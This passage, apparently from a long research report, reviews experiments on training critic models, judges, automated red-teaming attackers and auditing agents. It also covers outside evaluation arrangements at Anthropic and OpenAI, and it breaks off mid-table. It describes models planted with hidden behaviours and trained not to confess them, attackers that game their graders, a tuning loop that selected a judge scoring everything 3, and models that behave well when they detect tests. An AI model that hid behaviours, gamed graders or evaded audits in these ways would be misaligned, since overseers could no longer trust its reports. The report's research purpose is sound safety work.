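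The writer and the critic both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The critic first learned from example critiques written by a model with access to the test results. It then trained with reinforcement learning on 18,820 programming problems. The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. Its last two columns are shares of all programs.

| Critic | Programs that pass | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken |
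|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | – | – |
| Untrained model | 8.4% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| After learning from examples | 8.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.8% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| The same, with three rounds of revision | 15.2% | 8.1% | 0.9% |

Reinforcement learning made the critic much more useful to the writer but only slightly improved the accuracy of its verdicts. Xie and colleagues scored the verdicts with macro F1, which gives right and wrong programs equal weight and has a maximum of 100. The score rose from 61.2 to 68.6 when the critic learned from examples, and only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning.

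In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined this weakness using grade-school mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. They tried three rewards, all based on the writer's revised answer. The first was 1 if the revised answer was correct. The second subtracted the original answer's score from this, which doesn't change which critique of that answer is best. Under both of these rewards, the critic became too conservative. It encouraged the writer to leave answers alone, so wrong answers often survived along with right ones.

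The third reward was 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, and 0 whenever the revised answer was wrong. The critic trained on this reward became too aggressive. It corrected more mistakes but did not stop the writer from changing correct answers to wrong ones.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the critic believes that an answer is right with probability p. If it asks for a revision, the writer fixes a wrong answer with probability f and spoils a right one with probability b. If it approves the answer, nothing changes. Under the first reward, asking for a revision is worthwhile when

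(1 − p)·f > p·b,

and under the third when

(1 − p)·f > 0.2·p·b.

If f is 10% and b is 30%, the critic should object under the first reward only when it is at least 75% sure that the answer is wrong. Under the third reward, it should object when it is at least about 38% sure. The reward changes how readily the critic objects, just as pay changed the transcript reader's threshold in the section on human screeners. Under each of the three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

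Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the reward is 1 if the critic's verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In the second, the critic maximises

r_revision + β₁·r_verdict − β₂·KL,

where r_revision is 1 if the revised answer is correct, r_verdict is the first-stage reward, and the KL term penalises the critic for moving away from the model that the first stage produced. The first stage improved verdicts on both right and wrong answers, and the second made the advice more useful without losing that improvement. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, Xi and colleagues report a gain of 9.02% on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70% on others.

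### Right verdicts with poor reasons

A critic can also judge answers accurately without helping the writer much. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic on about 10,000 example critiques with correct verdicts. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, its verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before the training. But the writer, Qwen2.5-14B, solved 15.0% of the problems after reading its critiques, compared with 14.4% without any. The critic often reached the right verdict through poor reasoning, or found the mistake but gave only vague advice about it.

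RefCritic adds reinforcement learning with two rewards:

R = R_verdict + λ·R_revision.

R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. R_revision is the share of correct answers among several revisions, and the critic receives it only if it correctly judged the original answer wrong. Tang and colleagues trained first with λ = 0, which rewards only verdicts, and then with λ = 1. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after one revision, for Qwen2.5-14B and for R1-14B, a stronger reasoning model of the same size. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems.

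| Critic's training | AIME 2025, Qwen | OlympiadBench, Qwen | AIME 2025, R1 | OlympiadBench, R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 14.4 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 77.7 |
| Examples only | 15.0 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 78.7 |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 80.4 |
| Then both rewards | 21.2 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 80.3 |

The verdict reward improved the advice even though it was based only on the verdict, perhaps because a critic has to understand a mistake to judge hard answers reliably. The second reward helped the weaker model further but made little difference to the stronger one. Some of the second reward's apparent benefit may come from the extra training.

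A critic rewarded only for successful revisions would earn nothing for reporting some severe flaws, such as a model deceiving its users. A developer may need months to fix that, whereas a writer can often correct a mistake in a mathematics answer straight away. The verdict reward covers flaws that nobody can fix, but it treats every wrong answer as equally bad.

### Rewarding flaws that a checker confirms

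A correct verdict also doesn't prove that a critic found the real mistake. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most research on AI-assisted oversight has tested only the verdict. It provides long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. Researchers could use these notes to reward a critic for naming the right flaw.

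*RLAC* (2025) rewards a critic for finding a specific error. In one experiment, a writer produces a short biography and the critic names one fact as wrong. A checker then checks the fact against Wikipedia. If the critic was right, it earns 1 and the writer earns 0, and otherwise the rewards are reversed. With Qwen3-8B and eight-sentence biographies, the trained writer scored 0.889 for factual precision. A method that checked every fact scored 0.867 and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

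The method is efficient because the critic looks for the most likely error, but that error may not be the most harmful. Suppose a critic assigns a 90% probability to a birth year being wrong and a 30% probability to an accusation of fraud being false. Its expected reward is 0.9 for naming the year and 0.3 for naming the accusation, so it should name the year. If a false accusation did 100 times as much harm and the reward reflected this, the expected reward for naming the accusation would be 30. The critic also earns nothing for a real error that the checker can't confirm.

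### Judges tuned on a few cases

Developers can also improve a judge by rewriting its instructions and keeping the version that agrees best with human graders. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports on several months of doing this in production, with a second model proposing the changes. One judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. After it was tuned on 15 code directories, its scores exactly matched those of human experts on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

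If the full set includes the original 15, as Wahi's account of the labels implies, the judge matched about 12 of those and 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Some of this drop may come from the labels, because senior engineers scored only the original 15 and a model tuned to match their scores labelled the rest. The sample is also small and comes from one engineer's field report. But even a smaller drop would be a problem for a company that chose its judge by its agreement on a few cases.

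In an early version of the system, the second model replaced the judge's entire grading rubric with a placeholder. The judge's output then lacked the expected ratings, so the software recorded a default score of 3 for everything. Because most human scores were near 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected this version as the best, even though a judge that gives everything a 3 can't identify severe flaws.

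Even judges that worked made large mistakes about severity. One gave a service 4 out of 5 for robustness although it would run out of memory and crash; a human expert gave it 1. The judge also gave a 4 to a library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised its error handling as defensive. In a contract review, the tested system flagged an illegal three-year term, but the judge failed it for not flagging a stray semicolon.

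Wahi tried to make the code judge stricter by rewriting its rubric, but after four rounds of changes agreement had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score raised agreement to 51.9%. Wahi lists the tendency to rank trivial defects above serious ones as an open problem.

### Blind spots that pass from judge to model

When developers use a judge to train another model, the judge's mistakes can spread. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs. Their student models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". A student received a reward of 1 if the judge accepted its answer, 0 if the judge rejected it and 0.5 for "I don't know".

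The judges doubted correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The 750 training questions included twelve such capitals that the student, Llama-3.1-8B, already knew, and one strict judge rejected eleven of the twelve answers. After training, Llama refused questions about 98% of 187 other former-state capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. It still knew most of them, because when Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly.

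To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on the twelve training answers by hand and left everything else unchanged. With a more lenient grader, Llama refused 5% of the new capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Judges' mistakes about single answers spread much less. Students learned to repeat wrong answers their judge had rewarded, but few of these mistakes carried over to new questions.

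Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the two student models then refused 85% and 95% of the category. A majority vote can correct a mistake that only one judge makes, but judges from different companies tended to reject the same correct answers.

A developer who looked only at accuracy and the overall refusal rate would not have noticed that one student was refusing nearly every question in one category. Per 100 new questions, students of the strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered correctly, compared with 26.6 for students trained with random rejections that led them to abstain equally often.

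Yue and Vance avoided most of the loss by rewarding each student for giving the answer found in most of its own earlier samples. These students refused only 9% and 11% of the former-state capitals they had known. This remedy seems less promising for severe flaws, because a critic that usually overlooks a flaw would be rewarded for continuing to overlook it.

The experiment trained models to answer trivia questions, and nobody has shown that critics inherit blind spots in the same way. Yue and Vance also tried a task about refusing requests, but the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so they couldn't test whether the effect carried over. If it does apply to critics, they would be especially likely to develop blind spots for severe flaws. Training data contain few examples of such flaws, so a handful of wrong verdicts could determine how the critic treats the whole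 category. A judge that rejected a few correct reports of deception might train a critic to stop reporting deception, even if the critic could still recognise it.

Before training, developers can check for this by counting how often the judge rejects correct reports of each kind of flaw. After training, they can count how often the critic misses each kind.

### Why OpenAI's code reviewer often stays silent

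In everyday use, people stop reading critics that raise too many false alarms, a constraint that most of these experiments leave out. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated code reviewer that OpenAI uses internally and offers to customers. In October 2025, the reviewer handled more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

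OpenAI favours precision, the share of comments that are correct, over recall, the share of real flaws that the reviewer finds. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers will bypass a noisy reviewer, so it then protects nobody. Programmers also have to spend time checking each comment, and an apparent flaw may be something they intended. By their formula, the net benefit of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

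Suppose checking a comment causes a loss of 1 and a false alarm adds a loss of 4. If a missed flaw would cause a loss of 5, the reviewer should report it only when at least 56% sure. If the loss would be 1,000, about 0.5% is enough. The formula therefore justifies leaving out minor doubts but not possible disasters, whereas a single precision target for all comments would suppress both.

This argument has a limit, because programmers would soon ignore a reviewer that raised 200 alarms for each real disaster. Each false alarm probably does more harm than the one before. Users can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed problems with instructions. One of OpenAI's examples is to report only the most critical and most certain issues, which would leave out a critical issue that is still uncertain.

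OpenAI prefers the opposite balance for graders used in training. These graders can be over-sensitive because no programmer has to read their false alarms. They can also see extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues therefore recommend separate models for training and for review.

Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a useful sign that the comments were worth reading, but a reviewer rewarded on this figure could raise it by commenting only on easy, obvious flaws. The figure also doesn't account for flaws the reviewer didn't mention.

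OpenAI tested recall separately, using flaws that people had already confirmed. The reviewer found a large share of the high-severity ones even with a small computing budget. As Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, such a test can't assess new findings. It also can't count severe flaws that both people and earlier reviewers missed. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it could miss the same flaws in both roles.

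### The missing experiment on severity

CTRL, Critique-RL, RefCritic and RLAC use rewards that don't depend on how much harm a flaw would do. CriticGPT's raters could take severity into account, and OpenAI tested its code reviewer on known severe flaws, but neither project compared a reward weighted by severity with an unweighted one. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether weighting the reward by severity would make a grader miss fewer severe flaws.

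Weighting rewards by severity can also fail under GRPO because, like some other methods, it cancels out the overall size of rewards. If one of eight attempts finds the only flaw in a case, its advantage is 2.65 whether the reward is 1 or 100, so the weighting has no effect there.

Weighting rewards by severity does have an effect when different attempts find different flaws. If one attempt finds a severe flaw and another finds a minor one, equal rewards give both an advantage of 1.73. With rewards of 100 and 1, the severe finding has an advantage of 2.65 and the minor one −0.35, almost as low as the −0.38 for finding nothing. The critic would learn to prefer the severe flaw but also to stop reporting the minor one. A developer could avoid this by letting each critique report several flaws and adding up the rewards. To give more weight to cases that contain only a severe flaw, the developer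 could include them more often in training or stop dividing by the standard deviation.

A direct test could build on CriticGPT's method. The contractors who insert bugs would rate the severity of each one before any critic reviewed the code, so that a critic couldn't raise its reward by overstating severity. Researchers would train one critic with equal rewards for all bugs and another with rewards weighted by severity, then compare how many severe bugs each missed at the same number of false alarms. They should also leave one kind of severe bug out of training, to test whether the second critic had learned to detect harmful bugs in general or only the kinds that had earned the highest rewards.

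## Machine-learning experiments: automated red-teamers and auditing agents

Unlike critic models, which review work they are given, red-teaming and auditing agents choose where to look, so their rewards affect which flaws they search for as well as which ones they report.

### Why rewarding success narrows the attacks

Developers usually train a red-teaming model by rewarding it for its attack success rate. The model writes an attack, the target model answers, and a grader gives a reward of 1 if the answer breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't. A successful attack gets the same reward whether it is new or a copy of an earlier one, and whether it elicits an insult or weapon instructions.

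Suppose a red-teaming model starts with equal numbers of three kinds of attack. A common trick works 90% of the time and a less reliable one 60% of the time. A rare attack works only 5% of the time but exposes a far more harmful weakness. After each round of training, the model uses each kind in proportion to its share of the previous round's successes. After five rounds, the common trick makes up 88% of attacks, the less reliable one 12%, and the rare attack about one in two million. The average success rate has risen from 52% to 87%, so a developer who watches only that number will think training is going well.

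Real training doesn't follow this exact rule, and a KL penalty slows the change, but training still pushes the model in the same direction. As long as the success rates stay fixed, the model gets the most reward by always using its most reliable attack. Even if two attacks work equally well, keeping both adds no reward. Under GRPO, the model also learns nothing more from a goal once every attempt at it succeeds, and nothing restores the attacks that training has eliminated.

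One reliable attack is enough to show that the safeguards can fail, but a developer who wants to repair them needs more, because blocking that attack may leave every other weakness in place.

### Rewarding variety

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to get attacks that were both varied and effective. They trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. A language model first turned 5,000 earlier attempts by human testers into specific goals, each with its own test of success. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal. From the second attempt on, its reward was roughly

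success × difference from earlier attempts × brevity,

where the difference is 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier attempt. Because the terms multiply, a failed attack earns almost nothing however original it is, and so does an exact copy of a successful one. In the fullest version of the method, only differences in style counted, so the attacker couldn't earn the reward just by changing the subject.

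The table gives results on 654 goals the attackers had not trained on, averaged over ten attempts per goal. Variety is the average distance between attacks, where 0 means all the attacks are identical.

| Attacker | Variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Specific goals, one attempt at a time | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
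| Specific goals and a reward for variety | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, counting only style | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The attacker rewarded only for success produced nearly identical attacks. The fullest method produced much more varied attacks with a success rate 17 points lower, although results differed a lot between training runs. Counting only the best of the ten attempts would have hidden the contrast, because the success-only attacker and the attackers with a variety reward all scored 100% on that measure.

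The attackers also found an easier way to earn the success reward. Half of it came from a general content filter and half from the test for the assigned goal, so an attacker could earn half the reward while ignoring the goal, and most of the time they did. Attackers with a variety reward passed the goal-specific test only 3% of the time. Beutel and colleagues mention the option of multiplying the two halves, which would have removed this shortcut. But answers that pass both tests are rare, so the attacker might then have learned very little.

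The variety score is a proxy metric too. Attackers could raise it by padding their attacks with irrelevant text, so the reward also includes brevity. Attacks from an earlier "curiosity" method scored moderately well on variety but looked very similar to the researchers who read them.

A variety reward may also do little to encourage rare attacks. In the invented example above, a completely new kind of attack that works 5% of the time has an expected reward of 0.05. A variation on the common trick has an expected reward of 0.9 times its difference from earlier attempts, which is higher whenever that difference exceeds about 0.06. The attacker therefore earns more by rewording the common trick until no remaining version is different enough. If a success with the rare attack counted 20 times as much because of the harm it exposes, the rare attack would have the higher expected reward from the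 start.

### When a diversity term backfires

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to attack other models in pursuit of goals that content filters often miss, such as getting a model to leak data. Each training prompt named a specific aim and suggested a way to disguise the request. On the kinds of goal used in training, the attacker that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 34% for the untrained model. On other kinds of goal, it succeeded 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the untrained model.

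The trained attacker's successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore added a term that rewarded each attack for differing from a fixed set of the untrained model's attacks. In one setting, success fell a little on familiar goals but rose on unfamiliar ones, and the attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. In the setting that had worked best without the term, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded.

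The researchers can't explain the collapse. The two settings differed in the target model, the judge and the length of training, and each result comes from a single run. One possible cause is that they added the term to the success reward instead of multiplying the two, so an attacker could earn reward for odd text that never worked. The fixed comparison set also has a weakness, because an attacker could differ from it by repeating one unusual attack.

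The more successful trained attackers also tended to write more varied attacks, perhaps because their prompts already assigned different aims. In early experiments, Padmakumar and colleagues had trained an attacker on a single goal, with an automatic detector as the grader. That attacker wrote simpler attacks and gamed the detector more often. Assigning varied aims therefore looks like a safer first step than adding a diversity term, but it covers only the aims that somebody has thought of.

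### How variety changes during training

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker and a defender in turn. The attacks still tended to become alike, even though the defender kept learning to block them, and two published techniques for preventing this didn't solve it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a defender trained against such narrow attacks may be less robust to others.

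Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the decline over time. In each of three runs, an attacker with 14 billion parameters received a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. After every two updates to the attacker, the defender learned to refuse some of the attacks that had worked. Tava tested the attacker on 26 harmful behaviours that it had not trained on, with eight attacks for each, and calculated

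variety retained = Σ d(trained) / Σ d(untrained),

where d is the average distance between the attacks written for one behaviour and the sums run over the behaviours.

| Run | Variety retained after 4 rounds | After 8 | After 12 | First attacks that succeeded, untrained → round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 4% → 85% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0% → 58% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0% → 77% |

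In two of the runs, variety rose before it fell, reaching 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level within the first two updates. A developer who checked only at that stage would have missed the later decline. Across the runs, one broad style grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end, although one run finished with four styles in regular use.

The attacks also got longer, and the software that measures distance tends to rate longer attacks as more alike. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the final figures were 0.68 to 0.72, so length may explain part of the decline. Tava also decided to stop after seeing variety fall, which makes the result look more certain than it is. No run used a different reward, so the experiment can't show how much of the decline came from rewarding success alone.

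None of these experiments on variety measures how much harm an answer would do. Beutel's content filter, Padmakumar's judges and Tava's classifier only measure whether it breaks a rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues come closer, because their reward depends partly on how harmful and detailed the target's answer is. Their attacks still became alike, which suggests that grading harm doesn't preserve variety by itself.

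Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, rank findings by severity. Their system looks for the set of attacks with the highest total vulnerability score, but requires the set to meet a minimum level of variety and cover enough of six threat categories. Such a requirement is harder to evade than a reward for variety, because no number of extra successes can make up for failing it. On one open model, the system found 47 vulnerabilities, 21 of them highly severe, while human experts with the same query budget found 12 in total.

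This is weak evidence because the same team designed the search, the detector and the severity scale. The system also searches for attacks without training an attacker. A coverage requirement can encourage false alarms, since the system must report something in a category even if the model has no flaw there.

### Agents that look for hidden behaviour

Unlike a red-teaming agent, which starts with a behaviour to elicit from the target, an auditing agent has to discover what is wrong with the target. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing agents and their tools on 56 models built with planted behaviours.

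Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Some behaviours are obvious, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Two of the four versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all four not to admit to it, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training. In a summary published by Anthropic, they report that the models trained on documents admitted to the behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this last step and about 2% after its stronger form.

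The auditing agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It sends messages to the target, reads the replies and uses any extra tool it has. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it submits ten predictions of the hidden behaviour. The audit counts as a success if another model judges at least one of them correct. The agent audits each target 16 times with each set of tools.

This score doesn't penalise the agent for nine wrong predictions. At the best tool's success rate of 58%, a developer who investigated every prediction would check about 17 for each planted behaviour found. The score also gives flattery the same weight as a secret political loyalty, and the agent gets no credit for noticing a real flaw that Llama had before the behaviour was planted.

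Three of the tools get the target to write something other than a normal reply. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own. With text completion, the target continues plain text outside any conversation. Each tool also has a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results.

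| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the target's internal activity | 22.3% |

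User sampling, in which the target model has to invent users, helped the agent audit a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely noticed this behaviour in ordinary chat. With user sampling, the target invented people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

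Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

### Good evidence that the agent doesn't use

AuditBench also tests tools without the agent. One test asks a model to guess the behaviour from a tool's output. Another measures how often the output contains strong evidence of the behaviour. Some tools that do well on these tests don't help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

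Agents often underuse the text completion tool. In two thirds of the audits that offered the plain version, the agent never tried it. For document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, the agent with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time.

A tool can also distract the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target roughly a third as often as agents without them, and they spent many of those questions on ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering made targets report faults they didn't have, so agents followed false leads.

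Finally, an agent can see the evidence and misread it. One planted behaviour makes the target increasingly enthusiastic over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

A developer who rewards tool builders for the evidence their tools reveal may therefore end up with tools that don't improve audits. Rewarding the agent's final success avoids this problem, but the average success rate can also be misleading. Petri's summaries lowered the average. With them, the agent recognised a concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 audits instead of 60, but it recognised a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 instead of 17. A company that kept only the tools that raised the average would discard Petri, although running audits both with and without its summaries would probably catch more.

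### Should raising this score be the goal?

Before AuditBench existed, one of its co-authors, Sam Marks of Anthropic, wrote in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025) that an auditing researcher's job is to build tools that raise auditing agents' measured performance on standard tests. He argued that researchers who design faster or more accurate models know whether they are succeeding because they have trusted measures. He thought that alignment researchers, without such a measure, argue about which methods work, defer to a few prominent people and struggle to explain to newcomers what to work on.

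Marks gave major caveats. The field then had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits. He claimed only that agents' success had the right "shape" for a progress measure. He also said the tests would have to change as AI systems did.

Richard Ngo objected in the comments that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics, because they actively confuse people". In his view, the greatest scientific advances introduce new concepts, and nobody can specify beforehand which problems those concepts will solve. Physicists after Galileo, for example, would have had no idea which number to maximise to reach later discoveries. Ngo also thinks that disagreement and uncertainty about what to work on are normal in a productive young science. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, rather than optimise proxies somebody else designed.

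Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that he was proposing one particular metric after long thought, and that Ngo had not shown what was wrong with it. He said Ngo's argument would count equally against proposing any concrete problem, with or without a number attached. He also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real.

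Marks is right that the answer depends on the metric. The tool-to-agent gap supports his view, because researchers would not have discovered it without scoring whole audits. But Ngo's objection is a strong argument against making it the researcher's job to raise the score. As in the multitask model, the rewarded work would take time from other work, and researchers trying to understand how misalignment arises may go years without improving any agent's score. Using the score to check a finished tool is much safer than using it to decide whom to hire or fund.

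Fabien Roger, another commenter, doubted that small gains in the score mean much. He expects most auditing methods to find a given planted behaviour either almost always or almost never, so he thinks a tool that raises success from 50% to 60% matters much less than one that obviously solves a case where everything else fails. Some AuditBench results fit this view. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 15 of 16 with scaffolded text completion. However, the researchers had tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one. The user-sampling result above is cleaner evidence because it involved a behaviour they had not used for tuning.

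### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

A score on planted behaviours is useful only if the tools that raise it also help find flaws that nobody planted. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, said his largest concern about Marks's proposal was that they might not. Current models are bad at keeping secrets, so questioning them works well. Greenblatt doesn't expect questioning to work on the AI systems that worry him most, so doing better on today's tests may not help much with those systems.

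Marks also worries that if all the evidence comes from planted behaviours, researchers could develop techniques that work only on planted behaviours. Realistic test models also take a lot of work to make. He estimates that the first one took one person 8 to 12 months of full-time work, though he thought he could make another in 1.5 to 3 months.

Planting behaviours in a model probably makes some of them too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model, whereas a natural flaw may be more spread out. Scaffolded text completion did best on models trained on documents. It found 87% of behaviours after the weaker training against confession and 83% after the stronger. These models had been trained on thousands of documents describing their own behaviour, so they may simply repeat some of that text. A model that became deceptive in ordinary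 training would have no such documents to draw on.

The planted behaviours are also unusually well defined. A researcher can describe each in a sentence, and the grader checks predictions against this description. The models still show their behaviour in suitable conversations, because the extra training suppressed only confessions. A model that behaved well whenever it detected signs of a test would be harder to catch.

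Marks suggests testing agents on flaws that people discovered only after a model's release, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. These flaws arose naturally, but an auditing agent may have read about them in its training data. A company could reduce this problem by keeping some of its discoveries private and using them as tests. The tests would still include only flaws that somebody managed to find. With planted behaviours, researchers at least know one thing that the agent should have found, so they can measure misses.

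AuditBench offers indirect evidence on whether results carry over, because it plants the same behaviours in different ways. Among models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, 9 of the 12 tools made the agent less successful than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. A tool's value depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so it may not hold for behaviours that arise naturally.

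## Current practice: how outside evaluators of frontier AI are engaged and paid

The outside organisations that run auditing agents depend on contracts, donors and access, and AI companies changed many of those terms in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent observers evaluate its models from inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised outside evaluators similar access, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. By late November, METR had staff inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations.

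Most public argument about these arrangements concerns leniency, where an evaluator finds a flaw and plays it down to please whoever pays it or lets it in. Neglect is a separate bias, where the evaluator never looks for the flaw because nothing in the contract, the metric or the schedule rewards looking. Both affect the chance that the public hears about a severe flaw, which is roughly

P(the scope covers it) × P(the evaluator finds it, if covered) × P(the evaluator publishes it, if found).

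An honest evaluator can still leave most severe flaws unreported. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50% of a model's severe flaws are in areas the evaluator is allowed to examine, that it finds 60% of those, and that it publishes 80% of what it finds. The public then learns of 24% of the severe flaws. If the evaluator published everything it found, this would rise to 30%. If it could instead look anywhere, and searched just as well, it would rise to 48%.

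### Who pays

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded the nonprofit METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR relies on donors and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. During its talks with Anthropic, it expected to pay for the embedded work itself. It announced $71 million in new donor commitments over six months, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*.

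Anthropic pays its other main partner, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, and that pooled or government money should fund such evaluation in the long term.

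Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies under a separate business relationship. A severe finding by Faculty could therefore hurt a product that another part of Accenture is promoting. NPR found that neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release addressed this possible conflict.

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. One case can't show how common this is, but they also cite research showing that such incentives biased financial audits towards what management wanted. The Gujarat trial also suggests that these incentives bias audits, since auditors reported more honestly after plants stopped choosing and paying them.

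On the other hand, Accenture could easily survive losing the evaluation contract. A small nonprofit that relied on one developer's fees might not.

### Anthropic's three levels of access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is at the highest level, which adds employee-like access.

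Anthropic's employees can talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares this arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, though, Anthropic chooses its evaluators and decides how much access they get.

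SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio an incentive to soften its review. Nothing suggests that it has done so, but Anthropic could remove the incentive by publishing its criteria for expanding access and publication rights in advance, or by letting an outside body apply them.

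Anthropic names four conditions for outside evaluators of frontier models: enough expertise to notice when a test has failed, economic and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Only METR seems close to meeting all four. Anthropic pays Accenture, and SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms at length, and the table lists them beside Anthropic's.

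| Evaluator | Company | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No customer data, privileged material or model architecture |
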